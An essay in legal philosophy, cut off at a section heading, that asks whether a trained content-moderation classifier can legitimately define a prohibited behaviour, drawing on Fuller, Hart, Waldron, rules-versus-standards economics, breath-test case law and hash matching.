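# Whether a learned classifier can legitimately define a prohibited behavior

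## What it means for a classifier to define a prohibition

A learned classifier is a computer model that sorts new cases into categories after training on examples that people have already sorted. Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, AI companies use them to block dangerous requests, and tax authorities use them to pick out returns that may hide evasion. Each of these systems helps enforce a prohibition, and a person may lose a post, an account or money because of its output. Whether the model may also define what the prohibition covers is a question for legal philosophy, and a practical one for anyone who has to build or approve the system.

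A person accused under a written rule can read the rule and argue about it, but a classifier stores its version of the rule as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as criteria. This is in tension with the rule of law, the ideal that people in power govern through public norms and answer for how they apply them. The degree of tension depends on what the organisation uses the classifier for.

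### From labelled posts to a score

A hypothetical platform receives one million posts a day and bans "targeted harassment". Its published rule, the norm, prohibits users from posting abuse aimed at a particular person. No staff could read that many posts, so the platform trains a classifier.

Policy staff first expand the norm into annotation guidelines, with examples and edge cases. Annotators follow the guidelines to label several thousand past posts as harassment or not. A training program then runs each post through the model, compares the output with the annotator's label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the next output is slightly closer to the label. It repeats this many times over the whole set. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard industry pipeline and identifies two weaknesses in the labelled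 data. Annotators disagree about the same post, and relabelling old examples is often impractical when the guidelines change. A classifier can therefore reflect several interpretations of the norm at once, some of them out of date.

The finished model gives each new post $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the post belongs to the category. Someone at the platform then picks a threshold $\tau$, and a post counts as a violation when $s(x) \geq \tau$. Suppose 2,000 posts a day score between 0.8 and 0.9. If a manager lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, 2,000 more posts a day count as violations, even though the published norm and the model are unchanged.

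This process produces no written criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy"; it learns whatever patterns separate the two sets of examples. If most of the labelled harassment addressed the victim as "you", the classifier may rely on that pattern and give a low score to a vicious post written in the third person. An engineer who inspects the model will find millions of weights, none of which individually stands for "abuse" or "aimed at a person". The classifier is therefore opaque, meaning that nobody can trace its output to criteria that a person can read and check. The engineer can test it on any number of posts and record the results, but cannot look up what it forbids.

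### Models that take the written policy as input

Large language models can follow written instructions, so a platform can instead put the policy itself into the model's input and ask whether a post violates it. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes this with an input that combines an instruction, a policy $P$ and a piece of content $C$. The model estimates the probability that $C$ violates $P$ and returns a written rationale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work similarly. A developer supplies the policy when using the model, can revise it without retraining, and can read the reasoning the model produces before its answer.

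In practice, the public policy and the prompt given to the model differ, although they could be the same text, which would seem a large improvement for users. Palla and colleagues treat the prompt as a separate document, which staff tune for the model largely by trial and error. Staff check whether the prompt conveys the policy by comparing the model's decisions with human labels, as they would with an ordinary classifier. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same content, and Palla and colleagues give the example of switching from paragraphs to bullet points. A platform could therefore change what it removes by reformatting the prompt, even if every human reader thought both versions meant the same thing. This design also still uses a threshold.

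*Case as Judge* proposes a system closer to precedent. It stores past cases with their labels and classifies a new post by a vote among the stored cases that resemble it, so changing the policy means relabelling cases. People can inspect the precedents, but they cannot read why the system counts two posts as similar, because it compares numerical representations of them.

OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples could still outperform a model reasoning from the written policy, and that the reasoning model was too slow and costly to run on everything. It therefore used small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines. The harassment platform, with its million posts, would probably do the same, and the written policy would then never be applied to posts the fast classifier didn't select.

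### Three roles for one model

The same model, with the same weights and threshold, can hold very different amounts of power.

In the evidence role, the classifier's flag prompts a reviewer to read the post and the norm and decide. ARERA, the Italian energy regulator, uses AI tools this way to choose which companies to scrutinise, according to Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based automation* (2023), a study of automated decisions in European public administration.

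In the application role, the classifier removes posts without human review, but it applies a norm that exists independently of it. Speed cameras that issue fines automatically work in a similar way. The speed limit does not depend on the camera, so a camera that records 80 for a car doing 60 is wrong. Likewise, if a user shows that their post was not abuse aimed at anyone, the removal was a mistake and the platform should reverse it.

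When a classifier defines a prohibition, a violation is anything that scores above the threshold. Suppose a platform defines "targeted harassment" this way, and a user explains that a flagged post was an old joke between friends. The platform can fully answer the user by saying that the post scored 0.93, above the threshold, because the score alone determines whether a post is targeted harassment.

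We can tell which role a classifier has by what would count as a mistake. Under the first two arrangements, a person can compare the decision with the norm and find that it doesn't fit, but when the score is the definition, there is no separate norm to compare it with.

### How a flag becomes a verdict

A platform can announce that its classifier defines the offence. More often, I suspect, nobody would announce or even decide it.

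Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 posts a day and the platform employs 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer gets 250 posts, which leaves slightly under two minutes to read each post, its thread and any history between the two users. Confirming a flag takes one click, while overruling it requires reading the thread and writing a justification. Within months the reviewers confirm nearly every flag and no longer apply the norm that is still published on the website. The platform then uses their confirmations as new training labels.

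Galetta and Hofmann describe the same drift in public offices, where an official may do no more than push "the final button" on a result they cannot check. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output even when people know it is unreliable or other evidence contradicts it. Galetta and Hofmann also give a reason that matters more to a designer, which is that the official often cannot repeat the search by hand and would rarely have time to do so. Warning reviewers about bias does not reduce that workload.

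The influence also does not depend on a formal power to decide. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, calls such systems "engines of influence" because a tool that ranks or drafts for a lawyer or judge shapes which options they consider, even when they know it works by statistical pattern.

Regulators often respond by requiring a "human in the loop". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), in a passage on algorithms from its 2026 revision, notes that this demand draws on an old picture of the judge as a rational, impartial and accountable official. A reviewer with two minutes per post does not match that description. The presence of a human reviewer on the organisation chart is therefore poor evidence of which role a classifier holds. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the model is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the classifier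 is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped judging for themselves. The platform can tell which by having some reviewers judge a sample of posts without seeing the score or knowing which posts the classifier flagged.

### What the rule of law requires

At minimum, the rule of law requires people in authority to act within public norms instead of on their own preferences. Philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that. The requirements that a classifier puts at risk fall into two lists, one about the form of norms and one about procedure.

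The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote the first in *The Morality of Law* (1964), in which a king named Rex tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure yields a requirement. The short names below are David Luban's, which *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) adopts. The breaches are invented examples for the harassment platform.

| Requirement | Meaning | A breach on the platform |
|---|---|---|
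| Generality | Laws take the form of general rules | Staff set a lower threshold for one user they dislike |
| Publicity | Lawmakers publish the laws | The working guidelines stay secret |
| Clarity | People can understand them | The only full statement of the ban is a set of weights |
| Consistency | Laws do not contradict one another | One rule requires complaints to name the offender; another treats naming as harassment |
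| Feasibility | People are able to comply | Everyday phrases in a user's dialect score above the threshold |
| Constancy | Laws do not change too rapidly | Weekly retraining keeps moving the boundary |
| Prospectivity | Laws do not reach back to earlier conduct | A new model rescans old posts and penalises their authors |
| Congruence | Officials enforce the law as written | The classifier removes posts that quote abuse in order to report it |

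Fuller thought these requirements had moral weight because governing by rules treats people as responsible agents who can understand and follow the rules. Judging people by unpublished or retroactive laws, he argued, shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the eight requirements were rules of efficiency, and that poisoning has rules of efficiency too. Joseph Raz, who sided with Hart, compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife a better tool whatever it is used to cut. Fuller would object that a ban people cannot know disrespects them, and Raz that it works badly, so their disagreement matters little for the design of a classifier.

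A law addresses both citizens, who must comply, and officials, who must act when someone does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a secret law can still work well for the officials. A classifier is an extreme case because its threshold gives the platform's removal system an exact instruction for every post but gives users no guidance. Smooth enforcement therefore doesn't show that anyone had warning.

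The second list comes from *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, where Waldron criticizes Fuller and his successors for dwelling on the form of norms and neglecting how institutions apply them. Waldron's ten items include an impartial tribunal, the chance to present evidence and to argue about what the norm means for the case, reasons that respond to those arguments, and an appeal. Raz's list also includes independent judges, fair hearings and accessible courts. Waldron grounds these requirements in dignity. A person, unlike a dilapidated house, has a view of their own conduct and of whether the norm fits it, and a hearing is how an institution considers that view.

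The two lists reduce to three tests for judging a classifier. The first, notice, is whether people can know before they act what the norm forbids. It covers publicity, clarity, prospectivity and constancy, and also feasibility, since warning is useless to someone who cannot comply. In the United States, part of this test is constitutional law, because the vagueness doctrine voids penal laws that give no fair warning or invite arbitrary enforcement. The second, consistent application, is whether the enforcer treats like cases alike and follows the norm as stated. It covers generality, consistency and congruence. The third, contestability, summarizes Waldron's list and is whether a person can challenge a decision as wrong and get it overturned.

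These tests can conflict. Waldron concedes that argument unsettles the law, so a system that takes challenges seriously loses some predictability. A ban on posting more than ten replies an hour gives excellent notice but leaves almost nothing to argue about, while a ban on "abuse" does the reverse.

A platform that tells a user they harassed someone and then suspends them is judging that person, so it can hardly claim that it is only managing a service and not making law. Fuller gives this claim some support. He accepted that general rules do not suit every task, and he set "managerial direction" apart as a different way of ordering people's conduct. But he also remarked that once we stop regarding people as responsible agents, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him". The claim is more plausible for a filter that drops duplicate advertisements, because the filter acts on messages and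 does not judge the people who sent them.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

A classifier's accuracy is the share of its decisions that match the right answer, in practice the labels that careful human judges gave to a test set. Legitimacy is a property of whoever exercises power. Flores and Himma (2013), in *Law, Liberty, and the Rule of Law*, call governing institutions legitimate when they are morally justified in coercively regulating behaviour.

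Legitimacy and accuracy can exist separately. Courts make mistakes and remain legitimate; Raz describes them as institutions whose decisions are "binding even when wrong". A secret panel that decided cases in people's absence might get every one of them right, and Waldron objects to theories that identify a court by its output alone because they would count such a panel as a court. An accuracy figure also measures only outputs, so it would be the same whether or not anyone could have known the rule or answered the charge. Accuracy still bears on legitimacy, since a classifier that is wrong half the time fails on congruence however fair the appeals are.

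Raz's phrase applies only to decisions that can be wrong, since nothing else can be binding even when wrong. If a violation is whatever the classifier outputs, the classifier is 100% accurate by construction, so an operator who defines violations this way cannot cite its accuracy in its favor. Publishing an error rate concedes that the norm exists apart from the model.

### States and private companies

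Waldron's list concerns penalties, stigma and serious losses that a government imposes, and governments are the ones legally bound by such demands. In the European Union, principles of good administration bind EU bodies, and national bodies when they act within the scope of EU law. Galetta and Hofmann argue that for automated systems these principles require a fairly detailed legal basis in advance and, in each decision, detailed reasons that cover the information and data behind it. A public authority still has duties like these when it buys its classifier from a company, even though the company's engineers chose the training data and the tests.

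A private platform does not owe users all this merely because it is powerful. Its contract gives users what the terms of service promise, and the platform writes those terms. Some laws require more. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties of notice, reasons, appeal and reporting for online platforms. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people rights against certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", whether a company or a public body makes them. The reviewer with two minutes per post matters partly because of the word "solely". If that reviewer's click counts as a human decision, the protection may no longer apply.

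Where neither a contract nor a statute applies, the case for holding private power to the rule of law rests on argument alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have begun to extend the rule of law to private power, mainly in employment. The idea is older than that suggests, since English courts long ago required clubs and trade associations, as well as public bodies, to give people a hearing. Still, a regulator who wants to hold the harassment platform to Fuller's eight requirements needs a statute that contains them. In a country without such a statute, a user can appeal to fairness and to whatever the terms of service say.

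## Choosing the form of the norm: rule, standard or classifier

Whoever drafts a prohibition has to decide how much of its content to settle before anyone acts. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 mph, settles the content in advance. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves an official to decide afterwards what it required of a particular driver. The harassment platform's ban on abuse aimed at a particular person is a standard. The platform could instead have written a rule, such as a ban on sending the same user more than three unanswered replies a day, and users could have checked whether they were complying by counting their replies.

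A classifier looks like a third way, besides a rule or a standard, to define what a ban covers. For a platform with a million posts a day, it is by far the cheapest of the three. That is a serious reason to consider it, because a ban that is too expensive to enforce doesn't protect anyone.

### Counting the cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as an economic one. A lawmaker who writes a rule works out once what the prohibition means for each kind of conduct. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to work that out, and so does every adjudicator who later judges them. A rule therefore takes more work to create and a standard takes more work to use, so the better choice depends largely on how often people will use the norm. Detailed drafting is worthwhile for driving speeds, which millions of people choose every day, but not for a situation that arises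 once in ten years.

If a norm costs $F$ to create and $c$ for each case that somebody judges under it, then $n$ cases cost $F + cn$. Suppose the platform pays its reviewers 30 dollars an hour and faces these invented costs:

| Form | Cost to create (dollars) | Cost per post (dollars) | What the cost per post buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20,000 | 5.00 | Ten minutes to read the thread and weigh the context |
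| Rule | 200,000 | 0.50 | One minute to check a list of criteria |
| Classifier | 500,000 | 0.001 | Computing time |

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard once the saving on each post has paid for the extra drafting:

$$n^* = \frac{F_{\text{rule}} - F_{\text{standard}}}{c_{\text{standard}} - c_{\text{rule}}} = \frac{180{,}000}{4.50} = 40{,}000$$

The same calculation for the classifier and the rule gives a break-even point of 300,000 / 0.499, or about 601,000 posts. The standard is cheapest below 40,000 posts, the rule between 40,000 and 601,000, and the classifier above that. The platform passes both break-even points on its first day. Over a year of 365 million posts, it would spend about $1.8 billion applying the standard by hand, $183 million applying the rule, and less than $900,000 running the classifier.

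These figures leave out the people who have to obey the norm. Kaplow included them in his analysis and argued that people are more likely to follow a norm when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are about to do. Rules have this benefit, but a classifier doesn't. A user who wants to stay within the ban can read the platform's published standard and guess, but can't find out how the model will classify a post unless the platform lets users test a draft first.

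The figures also leave out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the classifier gets two posts in every thousand wrong that a reviewer with the written rule would have got right, or 2,000 extra mistakes a day. If each mistake costs the user and the platform a combined 20 dollars, that adds four cents per post, and the classifier is still much cheaper than the rule. If each costs 250 dollars, that adds fifty cents, and the classifier is more expensive at any volume. Wrongly removing a joke probably costs less than 250 dollars, but wrongly closing an account that somebody earns a living from costs far more. Most of that loss falls on users, so a platform that counts only its own costs will switch to a classifier sooner than it should.

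The platform can combine the forms by keeping the standard as its norm and using the classifier only to decide which posts people read. Scoring a million posts costs 1,000 dollars a day, and reviewing the 5,000 that the classifier flags, at ten minutes each, costs 25,000 dollars. The total is about 9.5 million dollars a year, eleven times the cost of the classifier alone and about half of one percent of the cost of applying the standard to every post. The platform would also need 104 reviewers, compared with the 20 in the earlier example, who had two minutes per post. The weakness is that nobody reads the posts that the classifier misses.

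### Fixed like a rule, unknown like a standard

Kaplow distinguished when a norm gets its content from how detailed it is. A speed limit with fifty adjustments for weather, vehicle and time of day is still a rule, because the lawmaker fixed every adjustment beforehand. By that test a classifier is in effect a rule, though more detailed than any a legislature could draft. Once the platform freezes the weights and the threshold, it has fixed the verdict on every possible post, including those not yet written.

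Ordinary rules have fixed content that people can read. These two properties come together so naturally that there was little reason to list the second. A classifier's content is also fixed, but nobody can read it. Users learn what it forbids when it scores their posts, much as a driver learns what "reasonably" required when the judge gives a verdict.

A classifier only partly resembles a standard, though. A standard that bans "abuse" uses a word that users already roughly understand, so they can argue that it doesn't fit what they did. The official's answer narrows the standard a little for the next person, and after enough decisions the standard has much of the content that a rule would have had from the start. A classifier's score of 0.93 tells the next user almost nothing. A classifier used alone therefore has the uncertainty of a standard without the arguments and answers that gradually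 reduce it.

In *The Death of Law?* (2021), the legal scholars Timothy Endicott and Karen Yeung distinguish three finer measures for comparing forms: guidance value (people can tell from the norm what to do), process value (officials can apply it with little room for abuse or dispute) and fidelity value (its results match the purpose behind it). The first three rows below follow their discussion of traffic law, and the last applies the same measures to the platform.

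| Norm | Guidance | Process | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | High: the driver can read it off the dial | High | Imperfect, since some drivers are safe at a higher speed |
| Blood-alcohol limit | Low: drivers can hardly tell their own level | High: an officer needs only a breath-testing device | Imperfect, since alcohol affects people differently |
| Ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" | Low, because the words are vague | Low: officials differ | High in principle |
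| Harassment classifier | Low | High | Depends on the labels, and shows only in testing |

A classifier's procedural advantages deserve some weight, because human officials can be very inconsistent in applying a standard. Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* recounts a study of US asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent. An applicant in that system might reasonably prefer to have a machine decide the case.

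Endicott and Yeung call a decision arbitrary when it does not respond to the reasons that ought to govern it. General rules are arbitrary in their own way, because lawmakers could have drawn the lines elsewhere. A tolerant drinker with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 may drive better than a novice at 0.05. Voters can see that mismatch, argue about it and ask their legislature to move the limit. A classifier also draws many lines that could have gone elsewhere, but a user can't point to one and say it is in the wrong place. Someone has to find the misplaced lines by testing the classifier on different dialects and phrases.

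### The claim that microdirectives end the choice

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would enact general goals, and machines would translate each goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every scenario. When a person faced a legal choice, the machine would send them the right command, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. A driver might see a limit of 52 mph on the dashboard, calculated for that car on that wet bend at that hour. The command is as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard, so on this account lawmakers no longer have to choose between clarity and fit.

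Casey and Niblett offered this as a forecast and said they were not recommending it. In a later article, they disclosed that Niblett co-founded Blue J Legal, a start-up that applies machine learning to law. The forecast has problems, but Niblett's interest in the company is not an argument against it.

A microdirective reaches the driver before the bend, whereas the platform's classifier evaluates a post only after the user has published it. Unless the platform builds a separate advance warning, it can't claim the main advantage of microdirectives.

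Setting the goal is a harder problem. Casey and Niblett acknowledge in the later article that lawmakers would need to state the law's objective more precisely than anyone has ever asked of them, and that the technology cannot supply it. A legislature could perhaps do this for road traffic, by choosing the fewest deaths for a given average journey time. The platform would struggle. If it tells the machine to minimise complaints, the commands will steer people away from unpopular opinions, since those draw complaints. If it tells the machine to minimise distress, the commands will protect a politician from accurate criticism. If it sets the goal as "no abuse aimed at a particular person", it has written its old standard into the goal, and somebody still has to decide what counts as abuse. In practice the annotators decide this post by post when they label the training data, where users cannot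 see how they interpret the standard.

Cheaper computing may change the tradeoff between rules and standards without removing it. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction favour standards, because people can find out more easily how an official would apply one. In the platform's invented figures, suppose that software cuts the cost of judging a post under the standard from 5 dollars to 60 cents. The rule then saves only 10 cents a post, so it takes 1.8 million posts to recover the cost of drafting it, instead of 40,000. Language models that apply a written policy may already be lowering the cost of using standards. If so, AI could let more prohibitions stay in broad, ordinary words.

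### Objections from agency and from reasons

Casey and Niblett's critics mostly accept, for the sake of argument, that the machine would be accurate. Endicott and Yeung think it would still replace law with what they call technological management, which directs each person's affairs by particular commands. They test each proposal by the principles of private and public agency. The first requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves, and the second requires the community to act through officials and institutions whose actions it can show to be reasoned.

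The two principles allow some uses of machines. Endicott and Yeung have no objection in principle to a device that judges from a person's driving whether they are impaired, and would perhaps let a machine mark the driving test. But they object to a proposal by the law professors Porat and Strahilevitz to infer from a dead person's digital traces how they would have wanted their property divided. Endicott and Yeung reply that the law of wills gives effect to what someone does, not to an accurate guess about what they wanted. Similarly, if a machine correctly infers that you are fond of your uncle and sends him a present, he has no reason to thank you.

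The distinction between acts and dispositions is useful in designing a classifier, although Endicott and Yeung do not discuss content moderation. Signals such as the age of the account, the user's past posts and the accounts they associate with improve a harassment model's accuracy. But a platform that uses these signals to raise a post's score is partly judging what kind of person wrote it. If the model uses only the post and the surrounding thread, the platform is judging something the user did. A platform that cares about private agency should be willing to give up some accuracy to limit the model to the post and its thread.

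In discussing public agency, Endicott and Yeung imagine an overloaded senior tribunal that wants to hand off its simpler cases. It could give them to newly qualified lawyers, who would hear arguments and give reasons but sometimes reach different results from the senior judges. Or it could commission a model, trained on its own past decisions, that predicts the senior judges perfectly. Endicott and Yeung prefer the junior lawyers, despite their mistakes, because they think the model would only simulate judgments, with nobody weighing the parties' arguments. A technical account of how the model reached an output would not turn that output into a reasoned decision.

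Few litigants would find that an easy choice. A hearing is limited comfort to someone who loses a case they ought to have won. Endicott and Yeung also assume that neither scheme allows an appeal. They say that a scheme with an appeal would be an intermediate case that might be compatible with the rule of law, and most systems that anyone would build are of that kind. The demand for public agency also applies only to governments, so it does not bind a private platform.

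The philosopher Tasioulas approaches the same issue by distinguishing conforming to a law from following it. Somebody who stays under 65 mph because their car is old conforms to the limit without following it. The American law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge need only produce opinions that persuade a panel of expert lawyers, whatever happens inside the machine. Tasioulas thinks this secures only conformity, and gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Its answers were mostly right, but the presence of snow didn't justify them. A harassment model that has learned that abuse tends to arrive at two in the morning would have the same problem, because the time of a post is not a reason to remove it under the ban, and a person whose post is removed is owed such a reason.

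Tasioulas adds that a human judge can commit to a decision and answer for it to the person it affects. Defenders of automation reply that people chose the training data, the model and the decision to deploy it, so people remain answerable. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but answers that responsibility for designing a system differs in kind from responsibility for a particular decision. The engineers answer to users as a group, but none of them can tell a particular user why a post had to be removed, because none of them made that decision.

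Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that a responsible person must express the reasons for a legal decision in language. Pasquale wants to preserve standards that people can put into words, against both rigid rules and brute-force prediction. Pasquale's example of automation at its purest is a red-light camera whose fine comes straight out of the driver's bank account, with no appeal. No official's bias can affect the fine, but Pasquale thinks this only moves responsibility from officials to the programmers who replaced them. Pasquale does not want the same safeguards everywhere, and accepts a chatbot that issues fishing licences but not a robot that hands down prison sentences.

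In all three arguments, the alternative to the machine is a person who has time to listen, but often no such person is available. Tasioulas reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India's courts and 100 million in Brazil's. The platform could not give a reasoned hearing to a million posts a day, and if it delayed the ban until it could, the people the ban protects would go unprotected. But it only has to offer a hearing to people who want one, far fewer than everyone who posts. Pasquale's requirement then seems feasible, provided the platform has kept a written norm for the responsible person to reason from.

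### Scorer's discretion

A platform that lets its classifier define the offence has no such norm. H. L. A. Hart described this situation in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he was answering sceptics who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

Hart's argument starts with a game that has no official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. To avoid quarrels, they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule still exists, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a ball clearly crosses the line and the scorer fails to count it, the players can say without contradiction that the ruling stands and that it is wrong.

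If players replace the scoring rule with one that makes the score whatever the scorer says it is, they are playing a game Hart called "scorer's discretion". The scorer cannot make a mistake in this game, because no other rule determines the score. A player who says "that was a goal" is only predicting what the scorer will announce. Hart thought that sceptics about law had noticed that courts' decisions are final and wrongly concluded that law was a game of this kind.

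According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges make law at the margins and denied only that this turns adjudication into scorer's discretion. Similarly, a platform reviewer has latitude over sarcasm between colleagues but none over forty threats sent to a named woman, and would be wrong to clear them. Hart's account of law depends on ordinary people being able to recognise particular acts as instances of the general classes the law names. Users can recognise the forty threats as harassment without asking anybody.

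When the classifier defines the offence, that shared ability no longer has a role. The platform could eliminate the hypothetical 2,000 mistakes a day by announcing that harassment means a score of 0.9 or more, and it would still remove the same posts from the same people. No removed post could then be a "false positive", a permitted case that the system treats as a violation. An appeal would consist of running the model again. The cost comparison would also be misleading, because it would omit the 250-dollar mistakes and make the classifier look cheap in a setting where nobody could count its errors.

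A defender of the definition role has a good answer to this. Plenty of respectable law rests on stipulation. No deeper fact settles whether 66 mph is speeding; a legislature picked a number, and that doesn't leave drivers at the mercy of a scorer. Hart allowed that people might even enjoy a game of scorer's discretion if the scorer was regular enough, and a frozen model is more regular than any human scorer, since friendships and grudges don't affect its scores. The platform can also still make mistakes that a user could prove, such as scoring the wrong user's post, running last month's model, or setting the threshold at 0.8 by accident.

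That answer shows that the definition role is coherent and doesn't amount to rule by whim, but the comparison with speeding is weaker than it looks. A car has a speed whatever a camera records, so other instruments can show that a reading is wrong. A score is a property of the model's response to a post, and only the model can measure it. Running the model again can expose a clerical error but not a misjudgment. The platform also tells users that they have committed harassment, and other people understand that accusation in its ordinary sense. A notice that read "your post scored above 0.9 on model 7" would be accurate and would carry much less shame. If the platform prefers to say "harassment", it is relying on the word's ordinary meaning, which it has officially given up.

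An organisation's records show when it has slid into scorer's discretion. Staff answer complaints by quoting the model's score. When the model and the written guidelines disagree, someone edits the guidelines to match the model. The decision log has no case in which a person marked the model wrong and the platform accepted the correction.

### Breath tests

Drink-driving law is the closest legislatures have come to making a device part of the definition of an offence. Many places have one offence of driving while impaired by alcohol, a standard that an officer and a court have to judge, and another of driving with more than a fixed concentration of alcohol, whether or not the driver was impaired. Endicott and Yeung defend the fixed limit even though it guides drivers poorly, because it protects them from officers who would apply a vague standard capriciously or badly.

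A breath-testing device measures alcohol in exhaled air. Where the law sets its limit in blood alcohol, the breath reading has to be converted, conventionally by assuming that a given volume of blood holds as much alcohol as 2,100 times that volume of breath. The actual ratio varies from person to person, so a driver whose ratio differs could argue that the device read above the limit while their blood alcohol was below it.

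California's legislature ended this argument by amending its statute to set the limit at 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that drivers could no longer answer this charge with evidence of their personal blood-to-breath ratio, because the statute now prohibited driving with that much alcohol in the breath and no conversion was needed. In *People v. Vangelder* (2013), the same court upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that breath-testing devices in general do not reliably sample air from deep in the lungs. The legislature had accepted approved devices of that type, and juries were not to reconsider that decision case by case. Drivers could still argue that the particular device had malfunctioned or been improperly calibrated or used.

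The arguments a California driver can make correspond to arguments a user might make against a classifier used to define harassment.

| The driver's argument | Can a court hear it on the fixed-limit charge? | The user's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| My body converts alcohol unusually | No | My post was a joke between friends |
| Devices of this type are unreliable | No | The model is bad at recognising jokes |
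| This device was faulty or out of calibration | Yes | This copy of the model gives wrong scores |
| The officer ran the test improperly | Yes | The platform scored the wrong post |

The comparison in the table fails at the third row, calibration, so the table does not show that a court could exclude most of a user's objections to a classifier and still call the process fair. A technician calibrates a breath-testing device with a sample whose alcohol concentration is already known from independent chemistry. If the device reads 0.12 on a sample of 0.10, it is wrong, even under California's statute, because the offence is having the alcohol in one's breath and the reading is only evidence of that. To calibrate a harassment model, the platform would need posts whose correct scores it already knew, and it can get those only by asking people to judge posts under the written ban. Calibrating the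 model therefore relies on a norm outside it, and without calibration the model has no counterpart to the third row.

*State v. Chun* (2008) shows how thoroughly a court can check a device before accepting it. New Jersey's statute defines the drink-driving limit only by the concentration of alcohol in the blood. Before letting prosecutors rely on a new breath-testing device, the Alcotest 7110, the state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to take evidence on its reliability, and independent software firms examined its source code. They found a programming error that could distort the result in some cases where a driver gave a third breath sample. The court accepted the device as generally reliable but required the manufacturer to correct the error. Prosecutors also had to prove that the device was in working order and that a qualified operator had run it according to the official procedure,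 and they had to give the defence the main calibration records. The programming error could count as an error only because a driver's alcohol concentration doesn't depend on the source code.

Courts accepted breath tests for reasons that do not automatically apply to a classifier. A legislature had openly chosen the limit, the quantity was physical, other instruments could check it, and it correlated well with the danger that the law was meant to prevent. The legislature also left the older standard in force. In *People v. McNeal* (2009), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence about a driver's personal ratio on the separate charge of driving under the influence, where the question was still whether alcohol had impaired the driver. A platform that wants the benefits of breath-test law could follow its method more closely by prohibiting something countable, such as the fourth unanswered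 reply in a day. Users would then know what was prohibited, and anyone could check the count.

### Matching known images and judging new ones

Online services already use both a list and a classifier to look for child sexual abuse material. Reviewers confirm that an image shows abuse and add its hash, a short numerical fingerprint computed from the file, to a shared list. When somebody uploads a file, the service compares its hash with the list. This finds only images that a person has already judged, along with altered copies if the method tolerates small changes. Images that nobody has reviewed aren't on the list, so services use a classifier to look for them.

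From January to June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sent 12,614 reports based on hash matching and 2,018 based on its classifier for new material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports (Anthropic, 2026). Matching produced about six times as many reports, but the counts don't show which method is more accurate, because they don't include how many reports of either kind were mistaken.

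Hash matching applies an earlier human judgment to every copy of an image, while a classifier predicts what a human would judge, so their errors have to be checked differently. A hash match is wrong when two different images have fingerprints close enough to match, or when a reviewer put a lawful image on the list. Someone can settle either question by looking at the two files. A classifier's report is wrong when the model has misjudged a picture, perhaps a parent's photograph of a child in the bath. There is no earlier human decision to compare the report with, so a person has to judge the picture for the first time.

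The software does not define the offence in either case. Legislatures have defined child sexual abuse material in words, and a person who receives a report can look at the image and decide that it doesn't meet the definition. Users cannot inspect a hash list, but they don't need to, because they can read the statute and see the picture. The method could go wrong if a service prohibited "anything on the list" and allowed staff to add whatever they liked, because the list itself would then define the prohibition, as a classifier's scores could.

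Kaplow's reasoning about frequency also supports hash lists for single items. Judging an image costs the same whether it circulates once or a million times, so the cost per copy falls with each copy the list catches. The harassment platform could use a hash list for repeated material, since campaigns of abuse often reuse the same doctored photograph or pasted paragraph. A reviewer could spend ten minutes and 5 dollars deciding, under the written ban, that a doctored photograph is abuse aimed at the woman it shows. If the image came back 10,000 times, human judgment would cost a twentieth of a cent per removal, and every user who challenged a removal could ask to see the decision behind it. A match would still need care where the context changes the meaning, as when the woman reposts the photograph herself to show what people have been sending her.

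## Giving notice of what is prohibited

A user who wants to obey the harassment ban needs to know what it covers before posting. Courts have worked out how much warning is enough, mainly by ruling on badly written laws. The US vagueness doctrine covers two faults, a lack of fair warning and an invitation to arbitrary enforcement. A law can have one fault without the other, and a classifier may well have only one.

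### What the courts struck down and upheld

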